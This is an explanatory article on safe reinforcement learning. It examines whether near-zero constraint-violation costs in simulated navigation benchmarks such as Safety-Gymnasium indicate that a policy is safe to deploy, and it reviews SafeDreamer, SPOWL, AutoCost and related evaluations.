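# Do Near-Zero Constraint Violations in Simulation Show That a Reinforcement Learning Policy Is Safe to Deploy?

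## Costs, constraints and the gap between a simulator and the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Its possible uses include robots, vehicles and power grids, where a bad action can injure people or break equipment. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem, usually by adding a second number, the cost, which the environment emits whenever something defined as unsafe happens. The agent must keep the total cost under a limit. Researchers do most of this work in simulators, and some of their methods now finish training with an average cost close to zero on simulated navigation tasks. Anyone who wants to put such an agent into a real machine has to decide how strongly that figure indicates that the agent will be safe there.

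### Policies, costs and the constrained problem

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a mapping from states to probability distributions over actions, written π(a|s). In current practice, a neural network usually computes those probabilities from sensor readings. At each time step t, the agent acts and the environment returns a reward r_t, a cost c_t and a new observation. An episode is the sequence of steps between one reset of the environment and the next.

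The task PointGoal1 illustrates these terms. It belongs to the benchmark suite that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Safety-Gymnasium* as an extension of OpenAI's older Safety Gym. The robot is a small body on a flat plane with two controls, one for turning and one for driving forward or backward. It has to reach a goal area in an arena with eight circular hazards. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the reward for each step is (D_last − D_now)β, the distance the robot has moved closer to the goal since the previous step, scaled by a constant β. When the robot reaches the goal, it earns a bonus, and the simulator places a new goal elsewhere without moving the hazards. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the next one starts with a new random layout. The robot has no map and receives only local observations, which include simulated lidar (a distance sensor) with 16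 readings each for the goal, the hazards and a vase.

The hazards are marks on the ground, so the robot can drive through them. The raw formula on Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page makes the cost grow with the robot's depth inside a hazard, but the default setting on its *BaseTask* page turns every cost into 1 or 0. The robot therefore incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends inside a hazard, whether at the edge or in the middle. Hitting the vase incurs no cost in PointGoal1.

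Summed over an episode, the costs give the cost return, which in PointGoal1 is simply the number of steps spent inside hazards. The cost limit, d, is the highest expected cost return that a designer will accept. Together these define a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a type of problem whose theory goes back to the mathematician Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

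E is the average across everything random, including the layout, the policy's choices and any chance in the dynamics. Many texts multiply the terms at step t by a discount factor γ^t, which gives later steps less weight, and a problem may have several costs with a limit for each. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) adopted the undiscounted form above for Safety Gym, with all unsafe events combined into one cost and d set at 25. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a policy meets that limit if it spends on average no more than 2.5 per cent of its time in unsafe contact.

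Since the limit applies to an average, single episodes can exceed it by a wide margin. A robot that stays clear of hazards in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps inside them in the tenth has an expected cost return of exactly 25, which satisfies the constraint. Stricter formulations exist. Kushwaha and colleagues describe instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, such as a vehicle's minimum distance from an obstacle. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high total cost and on the average over the worst outcomes. But the scores reported for benchmarks are usually plain averages.

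### How training brings the cost down

A designer could drop the constraint and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can compute the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training starts. If it is too small, the agent learns to be reckless, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. It trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, where the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. After each round, it compares the measured cost return J_c with the limit d and updates λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)), where α is a small step size. If the robot in PointGoal1 averages 60 steps in hazards against a limit of 25, λ rises by 35α and shortcuts through the hazards earn less reward in the next round; if it averages 10, λ falls. OpenAI's *Safety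 Gym* (2019), the post in which the same three researchers announced the older suite, compares the procedure to a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

Ji and colleagues ran several algorithms on PointGoal1 with the limit set at 25 steps in hazards per episode. PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, finished at 1.93 times the limit, or about 48 steps. A Lagrangian version of TRPO, a closely related algorithm, finished at 0.91 times the limit, or about 23 steps, and kept 72 per cent of PPO's reward. The Lagrangian version of PPO finished at 1.5 times the limit, with less than half of plain PPO's reward. Lagrangian methods also tend to oscillate around the limit during training, as the Lagrange multiplier overshoots and falls back. Policies that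 satisfy the constraint on this benchmark have often still taken about two dozen unsafe steps per episode, which is far from near-zero cost.

Much of the further reduction has come from agents with a world model, a network that learns from experience how the environment responds to actions. *DreamTest* (2026) describes how such a model starts from an initial state and predicts the observations and rewards that follow, so that it can generate whole episodes without contact with the real environment. The agent can compare plans inside the model or train its policy there. An experiment in *World Models* (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of a video game, with the aim of transferring the policy back to the game. In safe reinforcement learning, the model predicts cost as well as reward, and the agent applies the constraint to imagined episodes. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji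 and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a method of this kind. The "real environment" in such work is still a simulator, which stands in for a physical robot and its surroundings. The agent can therefore go wrong through errors in how the world model imitates the simulator or in how the simulator imitates the physical world.

### What Safety Gym measures

Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym to study safe exploration, the problem of avoiding dangerous actions while an agent is still learning. Trial and error in a simulator harms nobody, but they expected that some settings, especially those in which AI systems interact with people, would be too hard to simulate well, and that developers would have to train agents in the real world. They wanted to compare how much danger different algorithms create during such training. They recommended three measures: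 the average reward per episode, the average cost return per episode, and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the total number of steps.

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, lists the suite among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues then added more robots, multi-agent tasks and more realistic camera views to it, and moved it to current versions of the physics engine MuJoCo. They also published a library of 16 algorithms for it. As researchers put these suites to more uses, it became easier to confuse three largely unrelated quantities.

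*Cost during training* counts every unsafe step the agent takes while its policy is still changing. Ray and colleagues trained the point robot for ten million steps. A run with a cost rate of exactly 0.025, which corresponds to their limit, would have included 250,000 steps of unsafe contact. That would be intolerable on a physical robot, but in a simulator it uses only computing time. Cost during training also doesn't show how the finished policy behaves.

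The near-zero results refer to the *cost of the finished policy in the same simulator*. To measure it, the experimenter stops training, runs the policy for a number of episodes with fresh layouts and averages the cost returns. This average can be very low even if the agent incurred high costs during training, and an agent that was cautious throughout training can still end up with a policy that clips a hazard in most episodes.

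*Harm in the deployment environment* means injury, damage or loss in the real setting where the policy acts. Neither suite measures it. Ray and colleagues draw on system safety engineering, in which the practical way to reduce harm is to avoid hazards, the circumstances that lead to it. Their cost function therefore counts contact with simulated hazards. It does not measure whether that contact would have injured a person or damaged equipment. Ji and colleagues warn that transfer of their results to complex safety-critical applications "may be limited", and they leave trials on physical robots to future work.

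### The gap between simulator and world

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulator in which a policy trained and the environment where it is deployed. On a real robot, a wheel may slip on a dusty floor, a motor may respond late, or a sensor may miss a glass door. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a benchmark that lets experimenters add disturbances to a robot's control inputs, state measurements and inertial properties such as mass, all of which commonly differ between a simulator and a real robot.

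Distribution shift is the broader term for any change between training and use in the situations a policy encounters, and it can occur without a physical robot. For example, a policy trained on PointGoal1 learns with eight hazards and one vase. If it then runs in PointGoal2, it encounters ten hazards and ten vases in a larger arena, and contact with the vases now incurs a cost. Ray and colleagues proposed using such pairs of unmodified benchmark environments, which share a task but differ in their safety requirements, to study transfer.

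One common countermeasure is domain randomization. The developer trains the policy across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, such as friction, mass or sensor noise, in the hope that the real machine will fall within the range. Safety-Gymnasium's random layouts vary less. For PointGoal1, the documentation lists the positions and rotations of the robot and the objects as random, but no physical parameters. A low cost there rules out a robot that has only memorised one route, and is evidence that the policy can handle new arrangements of the same eight circles, but not that it can handle a different floor or a slower motor.

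### From a benchmark score to a safe robot

Suppose that a developer has a policy with near-zero cost on PointGoal1 and wants to install it in a small delivery robot. The argument from the score to the robot's safety runs through four quantities:

**low measured cost → low true cost in the simulator → low cost in the deployment environment → little harm**

Measured cost is the average cost over the evaluation episodes the developer ran. True cost in the simulator is the expectation in the CMDP formula, which the average would approach as the number of episodes grew. Cost in the deployment environment is what the same cost function would record if someone applied it to the real robot, where no program automatically records a 1 at each unsafe step. Harm is injury to people or damage to property. If any of these quantities is a poor guide to the next, the benchmark score no longer supports the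 claim that the robot is safe, though the robot is not necessarily dangerous.

| Step in the argument | Link that can fail | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measured cost to true cost in the simulator | Sampling | The evaluation episodes are too few to include rare violations |
| True cost in the simulator to cost in the deployment environment | Transfer | The sim-to-real gap or another distribution shift leads the policy into states where it violates the constraint |
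| Cost in the deployment environment to harm | Specification | The cost function leaves out some harms, or gives a trivial event and a grave one the same weight |

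## Near-zero-cost results in simulated navigation

Huang and colleagues released SafeDreamer in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. To their knowledge, it was the first algorithm to finish training with nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium when the agent received only camera images.

### How SafeDreamer plans

SafeDreamer's world model compresses each observation into an internal state and makes predictions from that state. Two other networks, called critics, estimate how much reward and cost will follow the last predicted step.

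In the basic variant, the agent makes a new plan before every action. The procedure, known as the constrained cross-entropy method, works as follows:

1. The planner draws 500 random action sequences, each 15 steps long.
2. The world model predicts the reward and cost that each sequence would bring.
3. The planner scales each predicted cost up to the length of a whole episode and accepts the sequences that stay under the cost limit.
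4. If enough sequences pass, the planner ranks them by predicted reward. If too few pass, it ranks all 500 by predicted cost, lowest first.
5. It takes the best-ranked sequences, computes their average and spread, and draws a new batch around that average. It does this for six rounds.
6. The robot executes the first action of a sequence drawn from the final round, and planning starts again from the next observation.

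Apart from a discount factor very close to 1, the test in the third step is

$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\hat{c}_i < b$$

where ĉ_i is the predicted cost at step i of the plan, H is the length of the plan, L is the length of the episode and b is the cost limit. With H = 15, L = 1,000 and b = 2, the predicted costs in a plan must add up to less than 0.03. A plan with even a single predicted contact, at a cost of 1, fails by a wide margin.

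This test covers only the 15 steps of the plan, so a plan that drives straight towards a hazard just beyond them can still pass. The second variant addresses this problem with a Lagrangian penalty. It ranks the accepted sequences by predicted reward minus λ times predicted long-term cost, which includes the cost critic's estimate of the cost after the plan ends. The multiplier λ depends on the cost of the episodes that the agent actually runs in the simulator. On the more crowded PointGoal2, the penalty made the agent more cautious than the basic planner.

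Both planners are slow because they evaluate about 3,000 imagined sequences for every action. The third variant, BSRP-Lag (short for background safety-reward planning with a Lagrangian), instead trains a policy network on imagined 15-step episodes, with a Lagrangian penalty on their predicted cost. The trained network then picks each action directly from the current state, without checking the action's predicted outcome first. The paper's headline result comes from BSRP-Lag, so it is not evidence about an agent that checks its plans before acting.

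### The evaluation and its result

Huang and colleagues based their main comparison on five tasks in which the agent receives only camera images. Two are PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, and CarGoal1 is the same kind of task with a robot that steers by coordinating two driven wheels. In PointPush1 the robot pushes a box to the goal, and in PointButton1 it presses a series of buttons while obstacles move around it. The team also ran PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 with vectors of sensor readings instead of images.

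On the vision tasks, each agent trained for 2 million steps. The team ran every experiment five times and measured the cost of the finished policies over ten episodes of 1,000 steps. They set the cost limit for these tasks at 2 and lowered the competing methods' limit from the usual 25 to match. This made the comparison fairer, because a Lagrangian method with a limit of 25 isn't pushed to reduce cost much below 25.

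BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that also combines a world model with a Lagrangian constraint, and incurred 94.3 per cent less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, the agent it extends, which does not take cost into account. On those two tasks at least, SafeDreamer did not keep its cost low by neglecting the goal.

The figure of 94.3 per cent is relative. Such a reduction would leave 1.1 unsafe steps per episode if the older method had incurred 20, and 2.9 if it had incurred 50. The paper also gives absolute averages for BSRP-Lag in three driving and racing simulations:

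| Simulation | What incurs cost | Comparison agent's cost per episode | BSRP-Lag's cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | A wheel skids | 580.1 (DreamerV3) | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | The car hits a barrier or fence | 56.36 (DreamerV3) | 0.43 |
| MetaDrive | The car collides or leaves the road | 14.1 (PPO with a modified reward) | 2.2 |

An average of 0.04 means one step of skidding in every 25 episodes. BSRP-Lag reached that average with a reward less than 2 per cent below DreamerV3's, but on FormulaOne its reward was about a fifth lower. In MetaDrive the car reached its destination in all ten test drives, but it averaged about two steps of collision or off-road driving per drive. The team trained and tested the car on the same road, varying only the positions of the vehicles, and described the resulting policy as safe.

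### Conditions behind the low cost

Each episode in these Safety-Gymnasium tasks begins with the robot in a safe region, and Huang and colleagues point out that the robot could satisfy the constraint by staying still. They mention this because earlier algorithms needed a lot of training to reach zero cost or, on some tasks, never reached it. A cost figure means little without the reward, because a robot that does nothing can score the same zero as one that navigates well. The safe starts also mean that the tests measure recovery from a bad position only when the policy has driven the robot into one.

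Low cost also depends on the quality of the world model. SafeDreamer normally learns to reconstruct the camera image from its internal state. When the team removed that part of the training on PointGoal1, the cost did not fall. On PointGoal2, a larger internal state reduced the cost further. Because unsafe steps are rare in the training data, giving them extra weight when training the cost model could also help. The team concludes that SafeDreamer is more likely to reach zero cost when its world model accurately predicts the safety-relevant parts of the state.

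However, an accurate model is not enough. One comparison agent planned with the simulator itself, so its predictions of the physics were exact, but it still struggled on PointButton1, where the obstacles move. The paper attributes this to the agent's short planning horizon and its lack of a critic to estimate later costs.

The cost limit is 2 rather than zero because a learned cost model may wrongly predict a small positive cost even when the robot is completely safe. With a limit of zero, every plan might then fail the test, and the planner would become too cautious to learn the task. BSRP-Lag did work with a limit of zero on some tasks, but it needed more training data. In tests on PointGoal1, lower limits brought the cost closer to zero but tended to reduce the reward.

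SafeDreamer also has to learn each task separately, and the paper acknowledges that this incurs substantial costs each time. It describes deployment on robots as possible future work.

### When low cost comes with low reward

Comparisons by other groups show how often agents achieve a low cost by giving up much of the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023), tested five methods without world models on six tasks, with zero cost as the aim. They explain why simply setting the limit of a CMDP close to zero tends to fail. An episode may contain thousands of steps, so a policy can easily break the limit somewhere, and the total cost gives the algorithm little help in working out which action was to blame. They therefore constrain the predicted future cost at every state the agent visits. (A method called AutoCost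 takes another route and changes the cost function itself.)

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), first trains a policy with a heavy penalty on predicted cost. At run time, it makes up to 20 small adjustments to each proposed action to bring its predicted cost under the threshold. On a pole-balancing task, 0.00 per cent of USL's steps were unsafe. On the Safety Gym navigation task, it had the lowest cost of the five methods, but 1.49 per cent of its steps were still unsafe, or about 15 in an episode of 1,000 steps. USL also earned a return of only 6.36 there, compared with 13.65 for an agent that ignored cost. A Lagrangian method earned 12.28, with 2.47 per cent of its steps unsafe. Zhang and colleagues describe USL's cost across the six tasks as almost zero, which is generous for the navigation task.

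Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, retested SafeDreamer alongside their own method, SPOWL. SPOWL also learns a world model, but it doesn't reconstruct observations and it plans only three steps ahead. They found that fixed limits for accepting plans stopped the agent from exploring when set too low and let violations rise steeply when raised. SPOWL addresses this by comparing plans with its trained policy instead of a fixed limit. It looks for plans whose predicted reward is no lower, and whose predicted cost is no higher, than the average for plans the policy would produce. Before each action, it compares the plan with the policy's own choice and follows the plan only if the critics rate it at least as good on both reward and cost.

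All agents in the comparison trained for 5 million steps on vectors of sensor readings. TD-MPC2, the world-model agent that SPOWL builds on, ignores cost, so its results give a rough idea of the reward available on each task. Doggo and Ant are legged robots, which are much harder to control than Point or Car.

| Task | SPOWL: reward / cost | SafeDreamer: reward / cost | TD-MPC2: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
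| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

SafeDreamer's cost was 0.3 or lower on five of the seven tasks, but on each of those it earned less than half of SPOWL's reward. It failed to learn the task on Doggo and Ant. The Ant failure was partly technical, because SafeDreamer needs episodes longer than 16 steps before it can start collecting data, and an Ant episode may end sooner. Other methods also had zero cost but earned no reward, as the Lagrangian version of PPO did on DoggoGoal1 with a cost limit of 2.

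The PointGoal1 figures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues reported that SafeDreamer had nearly zero cost and higher rewards than its competitors on the version of this task with vector inputs. Latyshev and colleagues measured an average cost of 10.3 ± 9.5 for SafeDreamer. Differences in the set-up may explain part of the disagreement. Huang's team had modified the sensor vector to make it easier for the world model to learn, and they calculated cost for these tasks from the model's reconstruction of the observation. Latyshev's team was also promoting a competing method, SPOWL, and did not repeat the camera-based experiments that produced the figure of 94.3 per cent. Even so, their result suggests that SafeDreamer's cost depends heavily on the inputs and the implementation, so near-zero cost should not be treated as a fixed property of the algorithm.

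SPOWL looks like the better compromise in this comparison, though the SPOWL paper also uses "near-zero" loosely. SPOWL's costs range from 0.3 to 5.4 unsafe steps per episode, and on PointButton1, where the cost was highest, it earned less than a third of TD-MPC2's reward. It was also far from safe during training, with an average cost of 0.0133 per step on PointGoal1, or roughly 66,500 over 5 million steps.

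The same experiments show that a developer cannot get these results by giving an ordinary algorithm a stricter limit. On PointButton1, the Lagrangian version of PPO averaged 33.6 unsafe steps with a limit of 25. With a limit of 2, it averaged 43.7 and earned almost no reward.

### Larger and less familiar benchmarks

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026) is a much larger comparison of safe reinforcement learning methods. It compares seven safety methods on eight navigation, walking and reaching tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. The benchmark runs entirely on graphics processors and simulates up to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. This speed let the team train each agent for 500 million steps, run most experiments ten times and evaluate the final policies over 128 episodes.

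No method consistently did best. In 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level, P3O had the highest reward among the methods that met the cost limit. FOCOPS did so in 6. The Lagrangian version of PPO met the limit in 96 per cent of the combinations but had the highest reward in only two.

The benchmark counts a policy as safe if its average cost is below 25, so it doesn't test for near-zero cost. On the easiest Point Goal task, an agent that ignored cost averaged 100.4, and five of the seven safety methods averaged between 24.8 and 25.2. The limit also exaggerates small differences. On this task, FOCOPS counts as unsafe at 25.1, while the Lagrangian version of PPO counts as safe at 24.9.

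Costs close to zero often appear in the results where an agent has failed. At the hardest level of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Five methods finished with costs between 1.1 and 1.6, but none earned a reward above 0.1. On Point Goal, one setting of the PPOSauté method brought the cost down to 0.2 and the reward to −0.6.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained three of the safety methods and plain PPO from camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no agent learned a meaningful policy, even when it was free to ignore cost. On the other three, the agents generally earned less reward than they did from sensor vectors and had more trouble staying under the limit. They conclude that learning safe policies from pixels "remains largely unsolved".

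This doesn't refute SafeDreamer's camera results, because the comparison included no method with a world model. The navigation tasks are also harder than their counterparts in Safety-Gymnasium, with more goals and denser hazards, and the scores are not comparable, according to the benchmark's paper. But the results do suggest that near-zero cost from camera images is exceptional. It would be useful to see whether SafeDreamer could repeat it on tasks like these, or whether SPOWL could, though SPOWL would first need a version that accepts images. The benchmark is also limited, because its physics engine doesn't yet support some types of collision and it tests only constraints on average total cost.

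The benchmark was fast enough for the team to study how much results vary between training runs. They trained each method 20 times on the easiest level of every task and calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for different numbers of runs. With two runs, the average margin of error was about 90 per cent of the mean score. It fell to 40 per cent with three runs and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree so closely that they gave a misleadingly narrow interval.

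SafeDreamer's main results come from five runs. The percentages may not carry over to a different algorithm and simulator, but a 94.3 per cent reduction in cost is probably too large to be due to a few lucky runs. Five runs are much weaker evidence for small differences, such as an average cost of 0.5 versus 1.

Navigation tasks also differ from many practical problems in that doing nothing is safe. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight algorithms on industrial planning problems, including scheduling power generators, managing supply chains and blending raw materials. In several of these problems, an idle policy violates the constraints. For example, an agent that never schedules maintenance for a compressor incurs a cost when the machine runs past its expected time to failure.

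Most of the problems are deterministic, so a conventional optimisation program can find the best plan that satisfies every constraint. The learning algorithms were much less reliable. The most successful, a Lagrangian version of TRPO, met a cost budget of 25 in five environments. No algorithm solved the blending problem or two chemical plant scheduling problems to "reasonable optimality", which the team defined as meeting that budget and coming within 35 per cent of the best possible reward. The team suggests that small changes to an action in such problems can suddenly make a plan infeasible, which destabilises algorithms that improve a policy by small adjustments.

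They also found large differences between cost at the end of training and cost in evaluation. In the compressor task, P3O and FOCOPS both had gaps of more than 100 units of cost and more than 30 per cent. A developer who relies on the final training curve without a separate evaluation could therefore badly misjudge the finished policy's cost, even in the same simulator. A budget of 25 means something different in the compressor task than in navigation, because the costs combine penalties for quite different kinds of violation.

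### What the results establish inside the simulator

The strongest conclusion from SafeDreamer is that an agent can keep costs low and still behave usefully. On at least two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, an agent learned from camera images to avoid nearly all hazards while collecting about as much reward as one that ignored them. SPOWL's results on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 support the same conclusion for agents that use sensor vectors. A designer whose agent incurs high costs on these tasks cannot attribute them to the tasks themselves, since better policies evidently exist.

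A near-zero cost score does not guarantee that the next policy trained with the same algorithm will be equally good. Each score describes a group of trained networks on one task, with one kind of input, and a developer who changes any of these has to measure the cost again. Papers need to report the reward alongside the cost, ideally with the reward of an agent that ignores cost, so that readers can tell careful navigation from inactivity. Reporting each training run separately would also help, since a developer will install only one of these networks.

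Huang and colleagues published more than 80 saved models with their code, so other researchers can easily run the same policies for thousands of episodes instead of ten and see whether the cost stays close to zero.

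## What the cost function counts as harm

A policy with zero cost has avoided the events its designers chose to count. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, these are simple events, such as entering a circle or touching a block. Ray and colleagues describe the older suite's environments as inspired by practical safety issues in robotics, "though not exact simulations of" them. How strongly a low cost indicates safety therefore depends on how well such events represent injury and damage.

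### The rules for an unsafe step

Safety-Gymnasium has a separate rule for each kind of object, and the designer of a task decides which rules apply.

| Element | What it represents | When the robot incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A dangerous area on the ground | It is inside the circle |
| Vase | A fragile object | It touches or moves the vase |
| Pillar | A large fixed obstacle | It touches the pillar |
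| Gremlin | A moving object | It touches the gremlin |
| Button | A switch, one of which is the current target | It presses a wrong button, except just after reaching a target |
| Boundary | The edge of a permitted area | It crosses from inside to outside |
| Speed limit | A maximum safe speed | It moves faster than the threshold |

*engine.py*, the file in Safety Gym's source code that builds the environments, has settings for finer measurements: a cost that grows with a vase's speed, a cost that grows with the distance the robot has pushed it, and a cost for coming too close to a gremlin. By default, however, the simulator reduces each of these to 1 or 0, as it does the hazard cost. The benchmark tasks also reduce the combined cost to 1 or 0, so a robot that rams a vase while standing in a hazard receives the same cost as one that only brushes the vase.

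The speed limits show how loosely a cost can be connected to harm. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the threshold for each robot is half the top speed that a PPO agent reached after a million steps of training. It therefore depends on how fast one algorithm learned to move, not on the speed at which the robot would fall or hurt someone. For the one-legged Hopper, the threshold rose from 0.373 to 0.740 between two versions of the benchmark, so a Hopper moving steadily at 0.5, which used to incur a cost at every step, now incurs none.

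### What a cost of 1 leaves out

Ray and colleagues defend adding up the costs by arguing that equal sums typically correspond to equal safety risk. That is plausible when the unsafe events are all alike, but much less so when a light touch and a hard collision each add 1 to the total.

Near misses count as 0, so a robot that passes a hazard at full speed with a centimetre to spare has the same cost as one that keeps well away. Because detours reduce the reward, the agent has an incentive to pass close to hazards. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports this behaviour in a simple test environment, where the agent that came closest to the best possible policy walked along the edge of the forbidden area. Such a policy has zero cost in the simulator, but on a real floor a small steering error could take the robot into the hazard.

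The cost function also assigns 0 to harms that the designer did not list. Ray and colleagues' version of PointPush1 contains a pillar that the robot can hit without penalty, so a policy could ram it in every episode and still have a perfect safety score. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite does not cover every form of constraint, such as human-centred concerns when people and AI systems work together. A delivery robot that blocks a wheelchair ramp or startles a cyclist would incur no cost under any rule in the table.

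### Two policies with the same cost

The cost return reflects how much time the robot spends in hazards, but not how that time is distributed. Suppose policy A clips the edge of a hazard 20 times in a 1,000-step episode, for one step each time. Policy B enters one hazard and drives straight through the centre, which takes 20 steps. Both have a cost return of 20 and satisfy the usual limit of 25.

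The table below compares them on other measures. The depth-based costs assume hazards with a radius of 0.3 (the default in *engine.py*) and grazes that go 0.01 inside the edge.

| Measure | Policy A: 20 grazes | Policy B: one crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost return, 1 per unsafe step | 20 | 20 |
| Cost return based on depth inside the hazard | 0.2 | about 3 |
| Separate entries into a hazard | 20 | 1 |
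| Longest run of unsafe steps | 1 | 20 |
| Longest run divided by episode length | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Eckel and colleagues built a metric on the last of these measures. They call it expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right]$$

Here D is a batch of episodes the agent collects between updates, τ is one episode in D, d_τ^max is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in that episode, and l_τ is the episode's length. The metric takes the worst episode in each batch and averages the results across batches. If every episode were like the ones above, policy B's EMCC would be 20 times policy A's.

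Eckel and colleagues designed EMCC to judge safety during training. They calculate it separately for the beginning, middle and end of training, and average only the worst tenth of the batches. On PointGoal1, they compared Lagrangian versions of TRPO and SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. The finished TRPO policies averaged fewer unsafe steps per episode than the SAC policies (27 versus 57), but TRPO had a higher EMCC in the last third of training (0.39 versus 0.10). In an episode of 1,000 steps, these EMCC values correspond to unbroken runs of about 390 and 100 unsafe steps.

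The comparison somewhat favours SAC because TRPO collected at least ten episodes per batch and SAC only one, and the worst of ten episodes will usually be worse than a single one. The exact ratio doesn't mean much with only three training runs per algorithm, but the results show that the two measures can rank algorithms in opposite orders.

EMCC can also be misleading on its own. In three of the four levels of Eckel and colleagues' test environment, the TRPO agent ignored the constraint and took the shortest route through the forbidden area. Because that route was short, the agent had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms late in training, even though it averaged about nine unsafe steps per episode when the limit was five. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost return.

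They also assume that one long violation is more harmful than several short ones, but whether that is true depends on what the hazard represents. If the circle is a patch of hot ground, policy B is worse, because the robot heats up for 20 steps in a row. If it is the top of a staircase, each of policy A's 20 entries could cause a fall. A plain circle in a simulator doesn't represent any particular danger, so no formula can determine which policy is worse.

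### How AutoCost reached zero

The choice of cost function also affects whether an agent can reach zero violations. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) investigated why agents in Safety Gym keep entering hazards even when the cost limit is zero. It tested the Lagrangian version of PPO and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits each update to a small change predicted to satisfy the constraint. With a limit of 0.5, both methods brought the average cost down to about 0.5. With a limit of zero, neither eliminated violations, even after training had levelled off.

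The first attempt used negative cost limits, which no policy can meet. At a limit of −1, the CPO agent stopped entering hazards but lost much of its reward, because CPO now updated the policy only to reduce cost. The Lagrangian agent behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

He and colleagues then turned to the cost function. The benchmark's cost stays at zero until the robot is already inside a hazard, so the agent gets no warning as it approaches. They replaced it with a cost for every step that brings the robot closer:

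$$c_t = \max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\; 0)$$

where d_t is the distance to the nearest hazard at step t. CPO quickly reached zero violations with this cost, but its reward suffered. The Lagrangian agent came close to zero and kept a satisfactory reward. None of the other formulas they wrote by hand gave both zero violations and a good reward.

AutoCost automates the search. It keeps the benchmark's own cost, which the paper calls the extrinsic cost, and adds an intrinsic cost. A tiny neural network with 41 parameters computes the intrinsic cost from the robot's lidar readings of the hazards. The search for good parameters imitates evolution:

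1. The program creates 50 networks with random parameters.
2. For each network, it trains a CPO agent and a Lagrangian PPO agent on the sum of the two costs.
3. It ranks the networks by the average extrinsic cost of the trained agents and keeps the best tenth. If more than a tenth have reached zero, it picks those with the highest reward.
4. It creates the next generation by adding random noise to the surviving parameters or rescaling them, and trains new agents.

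No network in the first generation led to zero violations, but increasing numbers did in later ones. He and colleagues selected the zero-violation network with the highest reward and tested it with a cost limit of zero. Over five training runs, both algorithms reached zero violations on the original navigation task and on three tasks that the search had not used, which involved pushing a box, avoiding pillars or both. Both also reached zero with a car-like robot. With a four-legged robot, only the Lagrangian agent succeeded, because CPO didn't learn the task with or without the added cost. The paper describes the rewards as comparable to those of ordinary agents, but also reports that the added cost lowered them for both algorithms.

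The evolved network assigns a cost to the area just outside each hazard, which creates a safety margin. The agents were trained to keep the sum of this cost and the benchmark's own cost at zero, but they never did. They kept entering the margin, where the benchmark counts no violations. A margin that He and colleagues tuned by hand also gave zero violations, but with much less reward.

The paper attributes the failures mainly to costs that are either 1 or 0, but its appendix defines the hazard cost as the robot's depth inside the hazard. If the experiments used that definition, a graded cost inside the hazard was not enough, and the agents needed a signal before they entered. The definition also affects how to read a near-zero score. If the hazard has a radius of 0.3, a robot at its centre incurs only 0.3 per step, so a cost return of 0.5 means at least two unsafe steps. A score of exactly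 zero means no unsafe steps under either definition.

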